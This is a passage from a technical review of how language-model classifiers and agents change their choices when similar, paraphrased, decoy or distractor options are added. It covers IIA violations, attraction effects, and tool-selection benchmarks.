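The base menu for each text had two labels, the right one (A) and the wrong one that Jev had rated most plausible in a separate run (B). The researchers then added one of five options. In the table, positive shifts are towards the right label. The typical shift comes from the researchers' squared-excess statistic, so it ignores direction and leaves out random variation.

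| Added option | Typical shift, banking / assistant | Average shift, new option last | Average shift, new option first | Top choice changed (banking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label from an unrelated domain | 0.20 / 0.23 | +0.046 | −0.009 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20 / 0.21 | +0.034 | +0.053 | 5.8% |
| Label most similar to A | 0.31 / 0.26 | +0.008 | +0.104 | 5.3% |
| Label most similar to B | 0.32 / 0.24 | +0.099 | +0.179 | 5.4% |
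| Paraphrase of B | 0.52 / 0.43 | +0.360 | +0.572 | 14.7% |

All ten typical shifts were statistically significant, so Jev violates IIA. For comparison, random variation between calls produced shifts of 0.15 to 0.17 nats. The shifts come from texts on which both labels had at least 5% of the probability. The last column covers all the banking questions, and repeating the same call changed the top choice on about 1% of them.

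The label from an unrelated domain received at most 0.1% of the probability, so under any random-utility model neither A nor B could have changed by more than 0.1 percentage points. But a shift of 0.20 nats turns an even split into 55 to 45, and it moves a probability of 10% by about two points. Since the base menu had only two labels, one of them must have gained probability. Rajput and colleagues left a regularity test to future work, but their figures already imply that regularity fails on individual texts.

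Rounding does not explain this. Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, which matters most when a probability is small. On texts where B had at least 10%, the typical shifts for the first four additions were still 0.21 to 0.30 nats.

### Similarity without attraction

Rajput and colleagues found a similarity effect when they added a label that resembles B. When the new label came last, the odds moved towards A by 0.099 nats (95% interval 0.073 to 0.124). An attraction effect would have moved the odds towards B, so this result rules out an average attraction effect for these labels.

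The unrelated label also moved the odds towards A, by 0.046 nats, so part of the shift is not due to resemblance. Subtracting this amount leaves a shift of 0.053 nats for the label that resembles B and −0.038 for the label that resembles A, which seems to lower A's odds slightly. Both corrected figures fit a similarity effect, although the second is only about two standard errors from zero.

When the label resembling A came first in the list, the odds moved towards A by 0.104 nats, as in an attraction effect. The evidence for a similarity effect is therefore consistent across positions only for labels that resemble the wrong answer.

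These labels were also not dominated options. They were similar and wrong for the text, but nothing in the list showed them to be worse than B in every respect. Rajput and colleagues leave a test with dominated options for future work.

### One paraphrase of the wrong label

Adding a paraphrase of B lowered the right label's average probability only slightly, from 0.656 to 0.640. Luce's rule predicts about 0.49 if the paraphrase and B have equal weights. B's own probability fell from 0.344 to 0.236, and the paraphrase received 0.124. Most of the paraphrase's probability therefore came from B, as elimination by aspects would predict, but the paraphrase received only about a third of the pair's total instead of half.

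Jev's pair shift was +0.365 nats and its pooled shift was −0.110 nats. Under Luce's rule these would be 0 and −0.693, and under full substitution they would be 0.693 and 0. Jev therefore falls between the two, at 53% of the way from Luce's rule to full substitution on the pair shift and 84% on the pooled shift.

The two percentages differ because the copies did not split their probability evenly, which a nested logit allows for. Dividing 0.110 by the gap of 0.475 nats between the two shifts gives m ≈ 0.23, which puts Jev about 77% of the way to full substitution.

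On average, no existing label gained probability when the paraphrase was added, so a random-utility model could fit the averages. But the results varied considerably between texts, and on a quarter of them Jev gave the paraphrase a higher probability than the original wording.

The label names do not seem to cause the shifts. For 200 texts, the researchers replaced each name with a neutral one, such as "Option 37", and moved the label's text into a description. The shifts were at least as large as before.

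### Longer lists and two comparison models

The odds moved further as the list grew. When Rajput and colleagues padded the two labels with unrelated ones, the typical shift was 0.26 nats with four options, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. Padding with labels from the same dataset had a smaller effect, reaching 0.80 nats with 255 options. (The larger lists also needed some unrelated labels, because the datasets ran out.)

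Padding the list with unrelated options also lowered the right label's log-odds, by an average of 0.31 nats at 255 options, and Jev's accuracy over all texts fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. A shift of one nat could lower a probability of 0.70 to 0.46 or raise it to 0.86, so a threshold tuned on a short list may work badly on a long one.

Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call had no such effect, changing the right label's average probability by less than 0.001. This fits a model that encodes the options of one question together but encodes different questions separately. In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) tested 21 open decision models and found that 19 also keep questions in the same batch independent.

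Rajput and colleagues tested the same additions on two other models. Kev-4B scores each option separately. With Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, they put all the options into one prompt and read off the probability the model gave to each option's name.

| | Jev | Kev-4B | Prompt readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from one added option | 0.20–0.52 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Pair shift for a paraphrase | +0.365 | +0.005 | −0.01 |
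| Pooled shift for a paraphrase | −0.11 | −0.56 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy with two options | 72.9% | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy with 255 options, unrelated padding | 62.7% | 57.8% | 49.7% |

Kev-4B behaves as Luce's rule requires of a model that scores each option separately. Its pooled shift is −0.56, slightly smaller in magnitude than −0.69, because the paraphrase was less attractive than the original. Under Luce's rule, this shift means the paraphrase had about three quarters of the original's weight.

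Adding one option typically moved the prompt readout's odds by 0.70 nats or more. These shifts went in opposite directions and cancelled out, so the readout's pair shift of −0.01 does not confirm IIA.

Kev-4B's results also show that satisfying IIA does not prevent a loss of accuracy. On these contested texts, its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points as the list grew to 255 options, while Jev's fell by 10. Spreading probability over more options cannot by itself change which one ranks first, so Kev-4B must have lost accuracy because some of the added labels outscored the right one.

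### Five paraphrases in a bank's menu

Ahmmed and Tuhin tested much larger families of near-duplicates, mainly on Laya-421M, an open decision model with 421 million parameters that encodes all the options together. They wrote 100 scenarios with four options each, then added up to five paraphrases of one wrong option.

In one scenario, a bank customer asks what the annual percentage rate is on a platinum rewards credit card and whether the card has an annual fee. The options are card terms, wire transfers, mortgage applications and finding a cash machine. With these four options, Laya gave card terms 0.911 and the cash-machine option 0.0295.

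Ahmmed and Tuhin then added five paraphrases of the cash-machine option, such as one about finding "physical bank ATM kiosks". If each paraphrase had the same weight as the original, the weights would sum to 1 + 5 × 0.0295 = 1.1475, and Luce's rule would give card terms a probability of 0.911/1.1475 = 0.794.

| | Before | Luce's rule, equal weights | Full substitution | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
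| Card terms (right) | 0.911 | 0.794 | 0.911 | 0.169 |
| Original cash-machine option | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.580 |
| All six cash-machine options | 0.030 | 0.154 | 0.030 | 0.817 |

The right option lost most of its probability to an option unrelated to the question. The pair shift is −4.66 nats and the pooled shift is −5.01 nats. Under Luce's rule with equal weights, these shifts would be 0 and −1.79 nats, and under full substitution they would be +1.79 and 0 nats.

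Luce's rule cannot explain these results, even if the paraphrases are given more weight. For card terms to fall to 0.169, each paraphrase would need about 30 times the original's weight, which would reduce the original option to about 0.005. Instead, the original option rose to 0.580. That rise violates regularity, so no random-utility model can fit it.

The researchers chose this scenario as an illustration, but the averages over all 100 scenarios also show growing harm. The last column is a new calculation from the published average. If each paraphrase has the same weight as the original, then under Luce's rule an option with share x has a family share of (k + 1)x/(1 + kx) after k paraphrases are added. This function is concave, so its average over scenarios cannot exceed its value at the average x.

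| Paraphrases added | Accuracy | Top choice changed | Average share of the copied option's family | Most that Luce's rule allows with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | – | 0.053 | – |
| 1 | 88% | 4% | 0.076 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 87% | 9% | 0.154 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 70% | 26% | 0.292 | 0.184 |
| 5 | 56% | 40% | 0.485 | 0.253 |

Adding one paraphrase had little effect, and the family's share stayed within the limit. Adding five gave the family nearly twice the share that Luce's rule allows with equal weights. However, Ahmmed and Tuhin do not report the original option's own average share, so paraphrases that were more attractive than the original could explain the averages. They rely on the bank scenario for their case against regularity.

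The likely mechanism is attention between the options. When Laya reads six descriptions of finding a cash machine, each can reinforce the others before the model computes any score. Adding the five paraphrases changed a right answer to a wrong one in 32 of the 100 scenarios. In those 32, the highest-scoring of the six similar options beat the right one by an average of 1.19 nats.

Jeva-4B, a larger decision model, first encodes the options separately, then passes them through layers in which they attend to one another. Its accuracy on banking questions fell from 30% to 11% after five paraphrases were added. *Jeva* (2026) reports that the model's predictions are stable when the options change order. That stability does not protect against duplicates, because a model can ignore the order of a list and still respond to how often an idea appears in it.

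### Why accuracy also fell for a separate scorer

Ahmmed and Tuhin describe their third model, Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, as scoring each option separately. Exact copies of a wrong option could then never change its top choice, because a right option that outscores the wrong one also outscores every copy. Yet five paraphrases cut the model's accuracy from 96% to 57%, which is puzzling.

One explanation is that some paraphrases outscored both the original and the right option. With five paraphrases, the wrong answer gets five more chances to be chosen. If each had an independent 10% chance of outscoring the right option, at least one would do so 41% of the time. A scorer that rates each option separately could therefore lose this much accuracy and still satisfy IIA.

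The model may not score options separately. The prompt Ahmmed and Tuhin used, given in their appendix, lists every option beside a letter and asks for the letter of the answer, so each option can affect the scores of the others. Geuter and colleagues, whom Ahmmed and Tuhin cite as the source of this model, also read answers from a prompt that lists all the options by letter.

A second test by Ahmmed and Tuhin favours this explanation. They added five paraphrases of the right option instead, and the average combined share of the right option and its paraphrases rose from 0.63 to 0.71. If each paraphrase had the same weight as the original, Luce's rule would predict at least 0.81, because the right option had already led in 96% of scenarios. If the model scores options separately, rewording must have made right options less attractive on average, yet often raised a wrong option above the right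 one. A shared prompt could produce both results without that odd asymmetry.

### Discounting similar options

Ahmmed and Tuhin's first remedy subtracts the logarithm of the number of copies from each option's score, which enforces full substitution when the copies are exact. For paraphrases, the method uses the model's internal vectors to give each pair of options a similarity between 0 and 1. It then estimates an option's effective number of copies by adding up its similarities to all the options, including itself, and leaving out any below a threshold. Six identical options each have an effective count of 6, so each score falls by ln 6, or about 1.79 nats.

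For Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD with five paraphrases, the discount raised accuracy on the main scenarios from 57% to 74%. On banking questions, it raised accuracy from 43% to 51% but lowered it from 75% to 72% on menus without duplicates. Before the researchers corrected for what all the vectors share, even distinct options in Laya had an average similarity of 0.80, so the method would have treated almost every option as a copy.

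The discount restored none of the 32 correct answers that the paraphrases had overturned in Laya. In the bank scenario, the cash-machine option led card terms by 1.23 nats, so subtracting 1.79 nats from that option alone would have put card terms first again. But joint encoding had also made the right options' vectors resemble those of the copies. On average, the right option in these scenarios had an effective count of 6.6, compared with 5.2 for the copies, so the discount penalised the right option more.

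### Blocking attention between options

For the second remedy, Ahmmed and Tuhin masked attention between options in Laya, so that the model processed each option using only that option, the question and the customer's text. They also trained small additional layers to help the model work without comparing options, and kept the similarity discount.

With five paraphrases, accuracy rose from 56% to 74%, and the copied family's average share fell from 0.485 to 0.046. Without duplicates, accuracy fell from 88% to 78%, and three further training runs averaged 74%. Comparing options directly evidently helps Laya when the options are distinct.

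To avoid that drop in accuracy, the researchers added a gate that turns on the mask only if two options have similar wording. The gate left the mask off for every menu without duplicates, which kept accuracy there at 88%. But it turned the mask on for every menu with one or two paraphrases, the mildest cases of duplication, where Laya did better without it. The mask lowered accuracy from 88% to 81% with one paraphrase and from 87% to 80% with two.

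The gains were also smaller on new data. The gated system raised accuracy only from 69% to 72% on banking questions with five paraphrases. The gate measures overlap between pieces of words, so it might miss two tools that do the same job but have differently worded descriptions. Ahmmed and Tuhin did not test paraphrases that share no word pieces.

### One yes/no question per option

A developer can also avoid the shared list by asking a separate question about each option, such as whether the text is about card terms. Rajput and colleagues tried this with Jev, asking all the questions in one call. Adding other options changed the log ratio of two options' yes-probabilities by at most 0.02 nats, so IIA held almost exactly.

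Picking the option with the highest yes-probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than giving Jev the whole list. With 128 options, it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 84.9% when Jev saw the whole list. Ties explain little of the difference, since options tied for first place in only 3.9% of calls.

This remedy makes scores comparable across menus, but it does not treat copies as one option. If a developer divides the yes-probabilities by their sum to get shares, each added copy lowers the other options' shares, as under Luce's rule. Per-option questions and similarity discounting therefore serve incompatible goals for near-duplicates. Feng's benchmark uses full substitution as its standard for a duplicated option, meaning that the two copies should split the original's total probability equally.

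Asking about each option separately worked less well in a related test on images. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, merged separate options into one and checked whether the merged option received the sum of their probabilities. In one case, a small decision model called d3-lite gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98 but "upper left or bottom right" only 0.31. Across merged menus, its probabilities were off by 14.8 percentage points on average. Separate questions reduced the error only to 11.6 points, and more options required more questions.

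Retraining d3-lite worked better. Noh and colleagues trained it on questions whose options they had reordered, merged, dropped or supplemented, using targets that kept each answer's probability the same however they grouped the options. The error fell to 5.8 points, and accuracy rose from 60.8% to 67.1%. Ordinary training on right answers also raised accuracy but made the model less consistent. When an option was dropped, the error in the relative probabilities of the others rose from 6.4 points before training to 12.3 after.

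### Why the two studies disagree

A paraphrase of a wrong label moved Jev's odds against that label, whereas five paraphrases of a wrong option could make that option win with Laya. The simplest explanation for the difference may be the number of copies. Rajput and colleagues added only one paraphrase when they tested Jev, and one did little harm to Laya either, as its accuracy stayed at 88% and the copied family's share rose by only 0.02. Laya's large losses began with the third paraphrase, and nobody has published the same test on Jev.

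The menus also differed. Rajput and colleagues used bare label names and balanced the order of the options. Ahmmed and Tuhin used names with descriptions and kept the order fixed. Their copies had names such as `atm_locator_clone1`, which appeared in Laya's prompt. Six names that begin with `atm_locator` repeat the idea of a cash machine more than paraphrases with unrelated names would. Position alone could also have a substantial effect, since moving Jev's paraphrase from last place to first raised the shift from 0.36 to 0.57 nats.

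The models themselves may respond differently. Rajput and colleagues infer from Jev's behaviour that it encodes options together, as Laya does, but TypeSafe has not published Jev's weights or training recipe. Joint encoding allows options to change one another's scores but does not determine the direction of the change. Training could teach one model to treat two similar labels as alternatives to each other, and leave another treating the repetition as evidence that the topic matters.

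Testing both models with one to five paraphrases, using the same texts and neutral names in balanced order, would distinguish between these explanations. The test would be affordable, since Rajput and colleagues' whole experiment cost less than a restaurant meal at Jev's prices.

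## Dominated options in other choices by language models

Adding a paraphrase of an option reduces how often the original is chosen, because the two are interchangeable. Substitution is an unlikely explanation when adding a dominated option changes the odds between the other options, since there is no reason to choose the dominated one. Marketing researchers have used dominated options since 1982 to study the attraction effect in people. Since 2023, researchers have also used them to test language models on choices between products, job candidates and investment portfolios.

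### The attraction effect in people

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Each option had two attributes. In one beer problem, the first six-pack cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and its rival cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A third beer, the decoy, cost $1.80 and was rated 40. The first beer, called the target, dominates the decoy because it costs the same and has a higher rating. The rival also has a higher rating than the decoy but costs more, so it doesn't dominate it.

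The target's share was higher with a decoy than without one in 18 of 24 comparisons between groups, the reverse of a similarity effect. The average gain was 9.2 percentage points, and one car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The average gain violates regularity and equals about 0.4 nats when starting from an even split.

The effect was smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students repeated the task without decoys. They had chosen the target 56% of the time with a decoy present, and now chose it 53% of the time. Huber and colleagues attribute the small difference to students repeating their earlier answers. The students had chosen the decoys only 2% of the time.

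Decoys that were worse on the target's weak attribute, like the beer with a quality rating of 40, raised the target's share by 13 points on average. Decoys that were worse only on its strong attribute, like a beer with the target's quality but a price of $2.20, between the target's and the rival's, added only 4 points. Perhaps a very poor beer stretches the range of quality and makes the rival's lead look smaller. But more extreme decoys, such as a beer with a rating of 30, did no better, so this can't be the whole explanation. People may also save effort by making the easy comparison between target and decoy and choosing the better one.

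In 2014, critics reported that the effect usually disappears when people experience the product, such as by tasting a drink, or when a picture replaces just one of the numbers, as when a hotel room's price is stated but its quality is shown in a photograph. They argued that pictures and tastes don't allow the comparisons that numbers do, and doubted that the effect matters much in practice.

*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) reviews this dispute before turning to language models. Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that the effect is reproducible if experimenters keep the main features of the original design. In adding that condition, they concede some of the criticism, since few real choices are presented as a table of two attributes.

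Still, some experiments have found the effect without such a table. Valkanova and Yordanov cite a 1999 study that found it when people judged job candidates from videos without numerical data. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which people chose between six dollars and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. When a plain pen was also available, 2% took the plain pen and 46% took the nice one. The log-odds of choosing the nice pen over the money rose by 0.45 nats.

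*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* reports a robust effect with star shapes, although earlier perceptual experiments had failed to find one. It attributes the difference to whether the target, taken as a whole, dominates the decoy while the rival does not. On this account, numbers help by making dominance easy to see, but the effect doesn't require them.

### Portfolios and a third option worse than both

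Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models pairs of portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. A typical pair might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models answered with a single letter. The researchers then added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the first two.

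If D is the change in the log-odds between the original two portfolios, the IIA index is

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)).

The index I equals 1 when the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the shift grows. The size of the shift is |D| = ln(2/I − 1). An index of 0.5 means a shift of ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, which would turn an even split into 75 to 25.

The table converts each model's index in this way after averaging it over menus, which somewhat understates the average shift. The fourth column, also a new calculation, divides the shift by the model's estimated sensitivity to returns. It shows roughly how many percentage points of expected return would move the odds by the same amount. The last column gives a similar index for two identical portfolios, where 1 means the model splits its choices evenly and 0 means it always picks the same position.

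| Model | IIA index | Shift (nats) | Equivalent in return (points) | Index for identical portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.8 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.73 | 4.5 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 2.6 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 6.6 | 0.797 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 1.10 | 2.8 | 0.072 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 1.09 | 3.8 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.88 | 1.8 | 0.008 |
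| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.74 | 2.4 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 | 0.269 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.000 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.2 | 0.836 |

All twelve models recognised dominance, always giving the higher probability to a portfolio that was better than the other on both counts. But adding a third portfolio that was worse than both still changed the odds between the original two.

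The ranking in the table is less informative than it looks, because log-odds can fall further in a model with strong preferences. One extra point of return changes the log-odds by about 1.5 nats for Gemma 4 and 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the shifts are converted to points of return, Llama's is more than twice Gemma's. Buchanan and Foster also found that the index depends on preference strength when they trained three versions of Llama to have the same attitude to risk but preferences of different strength. As the strength rose from 1 to 2 to 4, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50.

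A large shift may also change few choices. If a model picks one portfolio 99% of the time, a shift of 1.1 nats against it lowers that share only to 97%. A shift changes the most choices on menus where the model is close to indifferent.

Because the third option was worse than both others, the experiment tests IIA but not the attraction effect. It also had no control menu with a non-dominated third portfolio, so a longer list might have the same effect. For the GPT and Claude models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the odds from 50 answers per three-option prompt. Sampling noise lowers the index for these models because it counts shifts in either direction. The open-weight models don't have this problem, because Buchanan and Foster read those models' scores directly.

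### Is position bias the cause?

Buchanan and Foster observe that models with strong position bias also tend to have low IIA indices. Gemma 4 does worst on both measures and Llama 3.1 8B does best. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite always picked the same position when the portfolios were identical and still had an IIA index of 0.802, while Gemma 2 chose fairly evenly between positions and scored only 0.327. The rank correlation across the twelve models is about 0.42, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

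Changing the prompt gives a better test because it alters position bias within one model. With a differently phrased instruction, Gemma 2's index for identical portfolios fell from 0.80 to 0.17, but its IIA index barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.35. With the options in a compact table, Ministral's index for identical portfolios rose from 0.09 to 0.72, while its IIA index rose only from 0.82 to 0.86.

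Training results give similar evidence. An earlier version of the fine-tuned Llama had almost no position bias, with an index of 0.997 for identical portfolios, yet its IIA index was only 0.59. The IIA index rose to 0.80 after Buchanan and Foster trained the model with an objective that included examples with a dominated third option. Position bias may contribute to IIA violations, but removing it evidently isn't enough to restore IIA.

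### Job candidates and an inferior applicant

Valkanova and Yordanov ran the classic attraction design on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models that are now old. They asked each model to act as a recruiter for six jobs, including nurse, welder and full-stack developer, and told it that the two required qualifications were equally important. For the nurse job, the target candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care. The competitor had six years and three years, respectively, and the decoy had two and five.

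The researchers tested all six orders of the candidates. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and sampled GPT-4 600 times per menu. Adding the decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for all but mechanical engineer with GPT-4. The average gain was larger for GPT-4.

Valkanova and Yordanov present the effect sizes in charts, but with 600 choices per menu, GPT-4's gain from an even split must be at least about 7 percentage points to be significant at the 1% level they used. Some effects were far larger. In one ordering of the nurse problem, adding the decoy moved GPT-4 from almost never choosing the target to almost always choosing it.

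Position could explain part of that jump, because putting the decoy first moved the target from second place to third. But it can't easily explain the overall result, because the target and the competitor occupy each place equally often across the six orders. Choosing by position would therefore not favour the target.

The researchers then varied the decoy's qualifications. A decoy dominated by the target generally helped the target, and one dominated by the competitor helped the competitor. An attraction effect predicts this pattern, but a general disturbance from a longer list does not. Candidates worse than both the target and the competitor had little influence on the shares, which seems to conflict with the portfolio results. However, the hiring study measured changes in a share after averaging over orders, so opposite shifts could cancel, whereas the IIA index counts the size of a shift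 regardless of direction.

Valkanova and Yordanov added a warning to the prompt that explained the decoy effect, gave an example, and advised the model to compare candidates in pairs and ignore dominated ones. On average, the warning made no significant difference to either model's bias. GPT-4's bias shrank or reversed for house cleaners and social psychologists but grew slightly for the other jobs.

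The earlier study *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) gave less consistent results. It used frying pans, phones, cars and real estate to measure how a decoy changed the target's share in models with and without training to follow instructions. With GPT-4, the target gained 38 points when it was the more expensive product but an insignificant 5 when it was the cheaper one. With the instruction-tuned model Flan-T5, the target lost 18 points when it was more expensive and gained 20 when it was cheaper.

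### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have closely replicated the hiring experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest studies have different aims. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) examines how assigned personality traits change a model's biases, and includes a decoy question. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) adds decoys to product choices to test whether models that imitate particular people can predict those people's choices. A model could do this well by knowing about the attraction effect, whether or not its own choices show it.

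*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates shopping agents and adds 0.4 to the target's utility whenever a decoy is present. It takes this bonus from the literature, citing Itzhak and colleagues, so its results are not further evidence for the effect. A single fixed bonus is also hard to justify because the 2023 scores varied so much with the model and the target product.

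Reasoning may not remove the decoy effect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used 12,350 calls to compare reasoning models from four families with similar non-reasoning models on six biases, including anchoring and framing. The reasoning models were not reliably less biased. The study did not test the decoy effect, so whether a reasoning model would resist a decoy remains open.

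### What a dominated tool would look like

No published experiment seems to have added a dominated tool to an agent's list. The closest result comes from Rajput and colleagues, who rejected an attraction effect for similar labels in a routing model, but those labels were not dominated.

Suppose tools A and B both send email, and the model picks each fairly often. A is cheap and slow, and B is fast and expensive. The table adds D, which B dominates, and B′, a paraphrase of B.

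| What the entry states | A | B | D | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Sends an email | Sends an email | Sends an email | Delivers an email message |
| Delivery time | 60 seconds | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | Five seconds |
| Price per 1,000 emails | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.50 | 40 cents |
| Optional fields | Copy, attachment | Copy, attachment | Copy | Copy, attachment |

D does the same job as B but is slower, more expensive and has one fewer field. A does not dominate D, because D delivers faster than A. An attraction effect would therefore favour B over A. To more closely resemble the most effective decoys in the beer experiment, D could be the same as B except for a higher price, since price is B's weak point.

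B′ is not dominated, because it is no worse than B in any respect. It can therefore take a large share of B's calls and hide any attraction effect. Huber and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier experiments on people found no violations of regularity. The added options in those experiments took a substantial share of choices, whereas people hardly ever chose the dominated decoys.

D's missing field, like the copy field in Li and colleagues' email tools, matters only when the request calls for it, and a request with an attachment would turn D into a distractor. D would therefore have to be worse on delivery time and price. Its description would have to state the delivery time, because otherwise the model couldn't know that D is slower.

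Two more menus would strengthen the test. One contains only A and D. The model should pick D over A clearly more often than it picks D over B, which would show that it treats D as inferior to B in particular. The other contains A, B and a worse version of A, say with a delivery time of 90 seconds and a price of $0.15. This menu is as long as the menu of A, B and D, so comparing the odds of choosing B over A between the two removes the effect of adding a third tool. Huber and colleagues used the same idea, making each product the target for some students and the competitor for others.

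Dominated tools could also appear without an experimenter adding them. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant's old CV, left in a database, can act as a decoy for the current one. An outdated version of a tool could do the same for its successor. They also warn that applicants would have an incentive to submit a second, inferior CV. A tool's developer would have a similar incentive to list a worse version of the tool.

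### From numerical attributes to tool descriptions

The descriptions of the portfolios and of most job candidates used identical sentences and differed in two numbers. Tool descriptions are usually prose, and one may mention attachments while another mentions delivery receipts. Both may omit the price, so the descriptions often don't show that one tool is worse in every respect. If the attraction effect comes from visible dominance, as the human evidence suggests, it should be weaker for tools with ordinary descriptions than for tools with matching specifications.

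Some of the hiring results suggest that models don't need numbers to show the effect either. For the two jobs where one qualification was an academic degree, the effect was strongest when the decoy had the same degree as the target. With such a decoy, GPT-4 favoured the target even for the mechanical engineer job. A tool from the same service as the target, with one stated drawback, might have the same effect.

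Irrelevant similarity between candidates also affected GPT-3.5's choices. The decoy raised the target's share only when both had the same gender, which the prompt conveyed through the words "his" and "her". Shared server names or similar wording might likewise lead a model to compare two tools with each other. GPT-4 showed no significant difference between same-gender and different-gender pairs, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

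Another obstacle is that a decoy can barely raise a tool's share if agents already choose that tool almost every time. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with people choosing between the same products in simulated shopping. Ratings, prices, order and promotional messages each changed people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage points, while the effects on agents reached 90 points or more. When a single attribute has that much influence, agents will often choose the same tool in nearly every trial.

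The IIA violations carry over to tool choice more readily than the attraction effect, because they don't depend on the model noticing that one tool dominates another. Twelve models violated IIA when choosing between portfolios, and violations also appeared in the experiments on tool wording, with ordinary descriptions. The only evidence so far for attraction between tools is an analogy with two older models that chose job candidates without writing out any reasoning. That is enough reason to test for the effect, but not enough to predict its size.

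## Agent benchmarks that add distractor and look-alike tools

Several agent benchmarks from 2026, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, add wrong tools to the menu and record how often the agent still calls the right tool or finishes the task. They cover more tools and models than the experiments on tool wording, but accuracy is a poor measure of whether IIA holds.

### Why accuracy is a poor test of IIA

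Adding distractors can lower accuracy even when IIA holds exactly. Suppose the right tool has 99 times the weight of each distractor. Under Luce's rule, the agent picks it with probability 0.99 with one distractor, 0.91 with ten and 0.25 with 300. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026), Claude's accuracy on 78 easy requests fell from 100% when it saw only the correct tool to 94.9% when it saw five tools, a drop that every random-utility model allows.

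Steady accuracy doesn't support IIA either, because a shift in log-odds changes accuracy very little when the right tool's share is already near 1. If its share is 0.99, its log-odds against everything else are ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60. A one-nat shift against it lowers the log-odds to 3.60, which is a share of 0.973. From a share of 0.60, the same shift lowers the log-odds from 0.41 to −0.59 and the share to 0.356.

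| Starting share | After a 1-nat fall | After a 1-nat rise | Calls per menu to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.973 | 0.996 | about 1,100 |
| 0.60 | 0.356 | 0.803 | about 70 |

The fall is 1.7 percentage points in the first case and 24 in the second. The last column assumes independent calls, 80% power and a 5% significance level.

*ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave models mathematics problems along with tools for the individual steps, then added five distractors from the same branch of mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy barely changed, from 99.2% to 99.0%, but the share of problems on which it called any tool rose from 5.4% to 18.9%, a shift of 1.4 nats in log-odds. Its tool choices hardly affected its accuracy because it could solve nearly every problem without tools. The rise in tool calls doesn't show a violation of IIA, because many of the extra calls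 may have gone to the distractors. When Gemini had only distractors, it called one on 17.6% of problems.

### Look-alike tools in DynamicMCPBench

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) generated tasks from 121 live MCP servers and tested 24 models on 750 of those tasks. Each menu held the tools the task needed plus eight distractors, half of which had the same name as another tool but came from a different server. The best model succeeded in all three attempts on 51% of the tasks.

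When the researchers then varied the share of look-alikes among the distractors from 0 to 1, using five models and 350 tasks, accuracy stayed flat. Agents called the right tool on the wrong server in only about 1% of runs, even when every distractor was a look-alike.

They also compared six ways of picking distractors, including at random, by similar description and from the same server. They had predicted that distractors with similar descriptions would produce at least 15 percentage points more wrong-server calls than random ones. The difference was 0.6 points for both models tested, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 61% for GLM and from 55% to 59% for DeepSeek.

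This is good evidence that look-alikes rarely mislead capable agents on such tasks, but it leaves their effect on the odds almost unknown. The 0.6% error rate is two errors in 350 trials, compared with none for random distractors. Those counts are consistent with no shift in the log-odds and also with a shift of several nats.

Accuracy here was far below its maximum, but mostly for reasons unrelated to look-alike tools. Of the failures that Kamiński and colleagues classified across all 24 models, 49% came from not gathering all the required information and only 1.5% from calls to the wrong server. Wrong-server calls could therefore double without noticeably changing accuracy.

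The look-alikes also weren't always near-duplicates. Some tasks name the server the user wants, so a tool with the same name on another server is a distractor. The researchers also swapped one kind of distractor for another instead of adding a tool to a fixed menu.

### Longer menus in ComplexMCP

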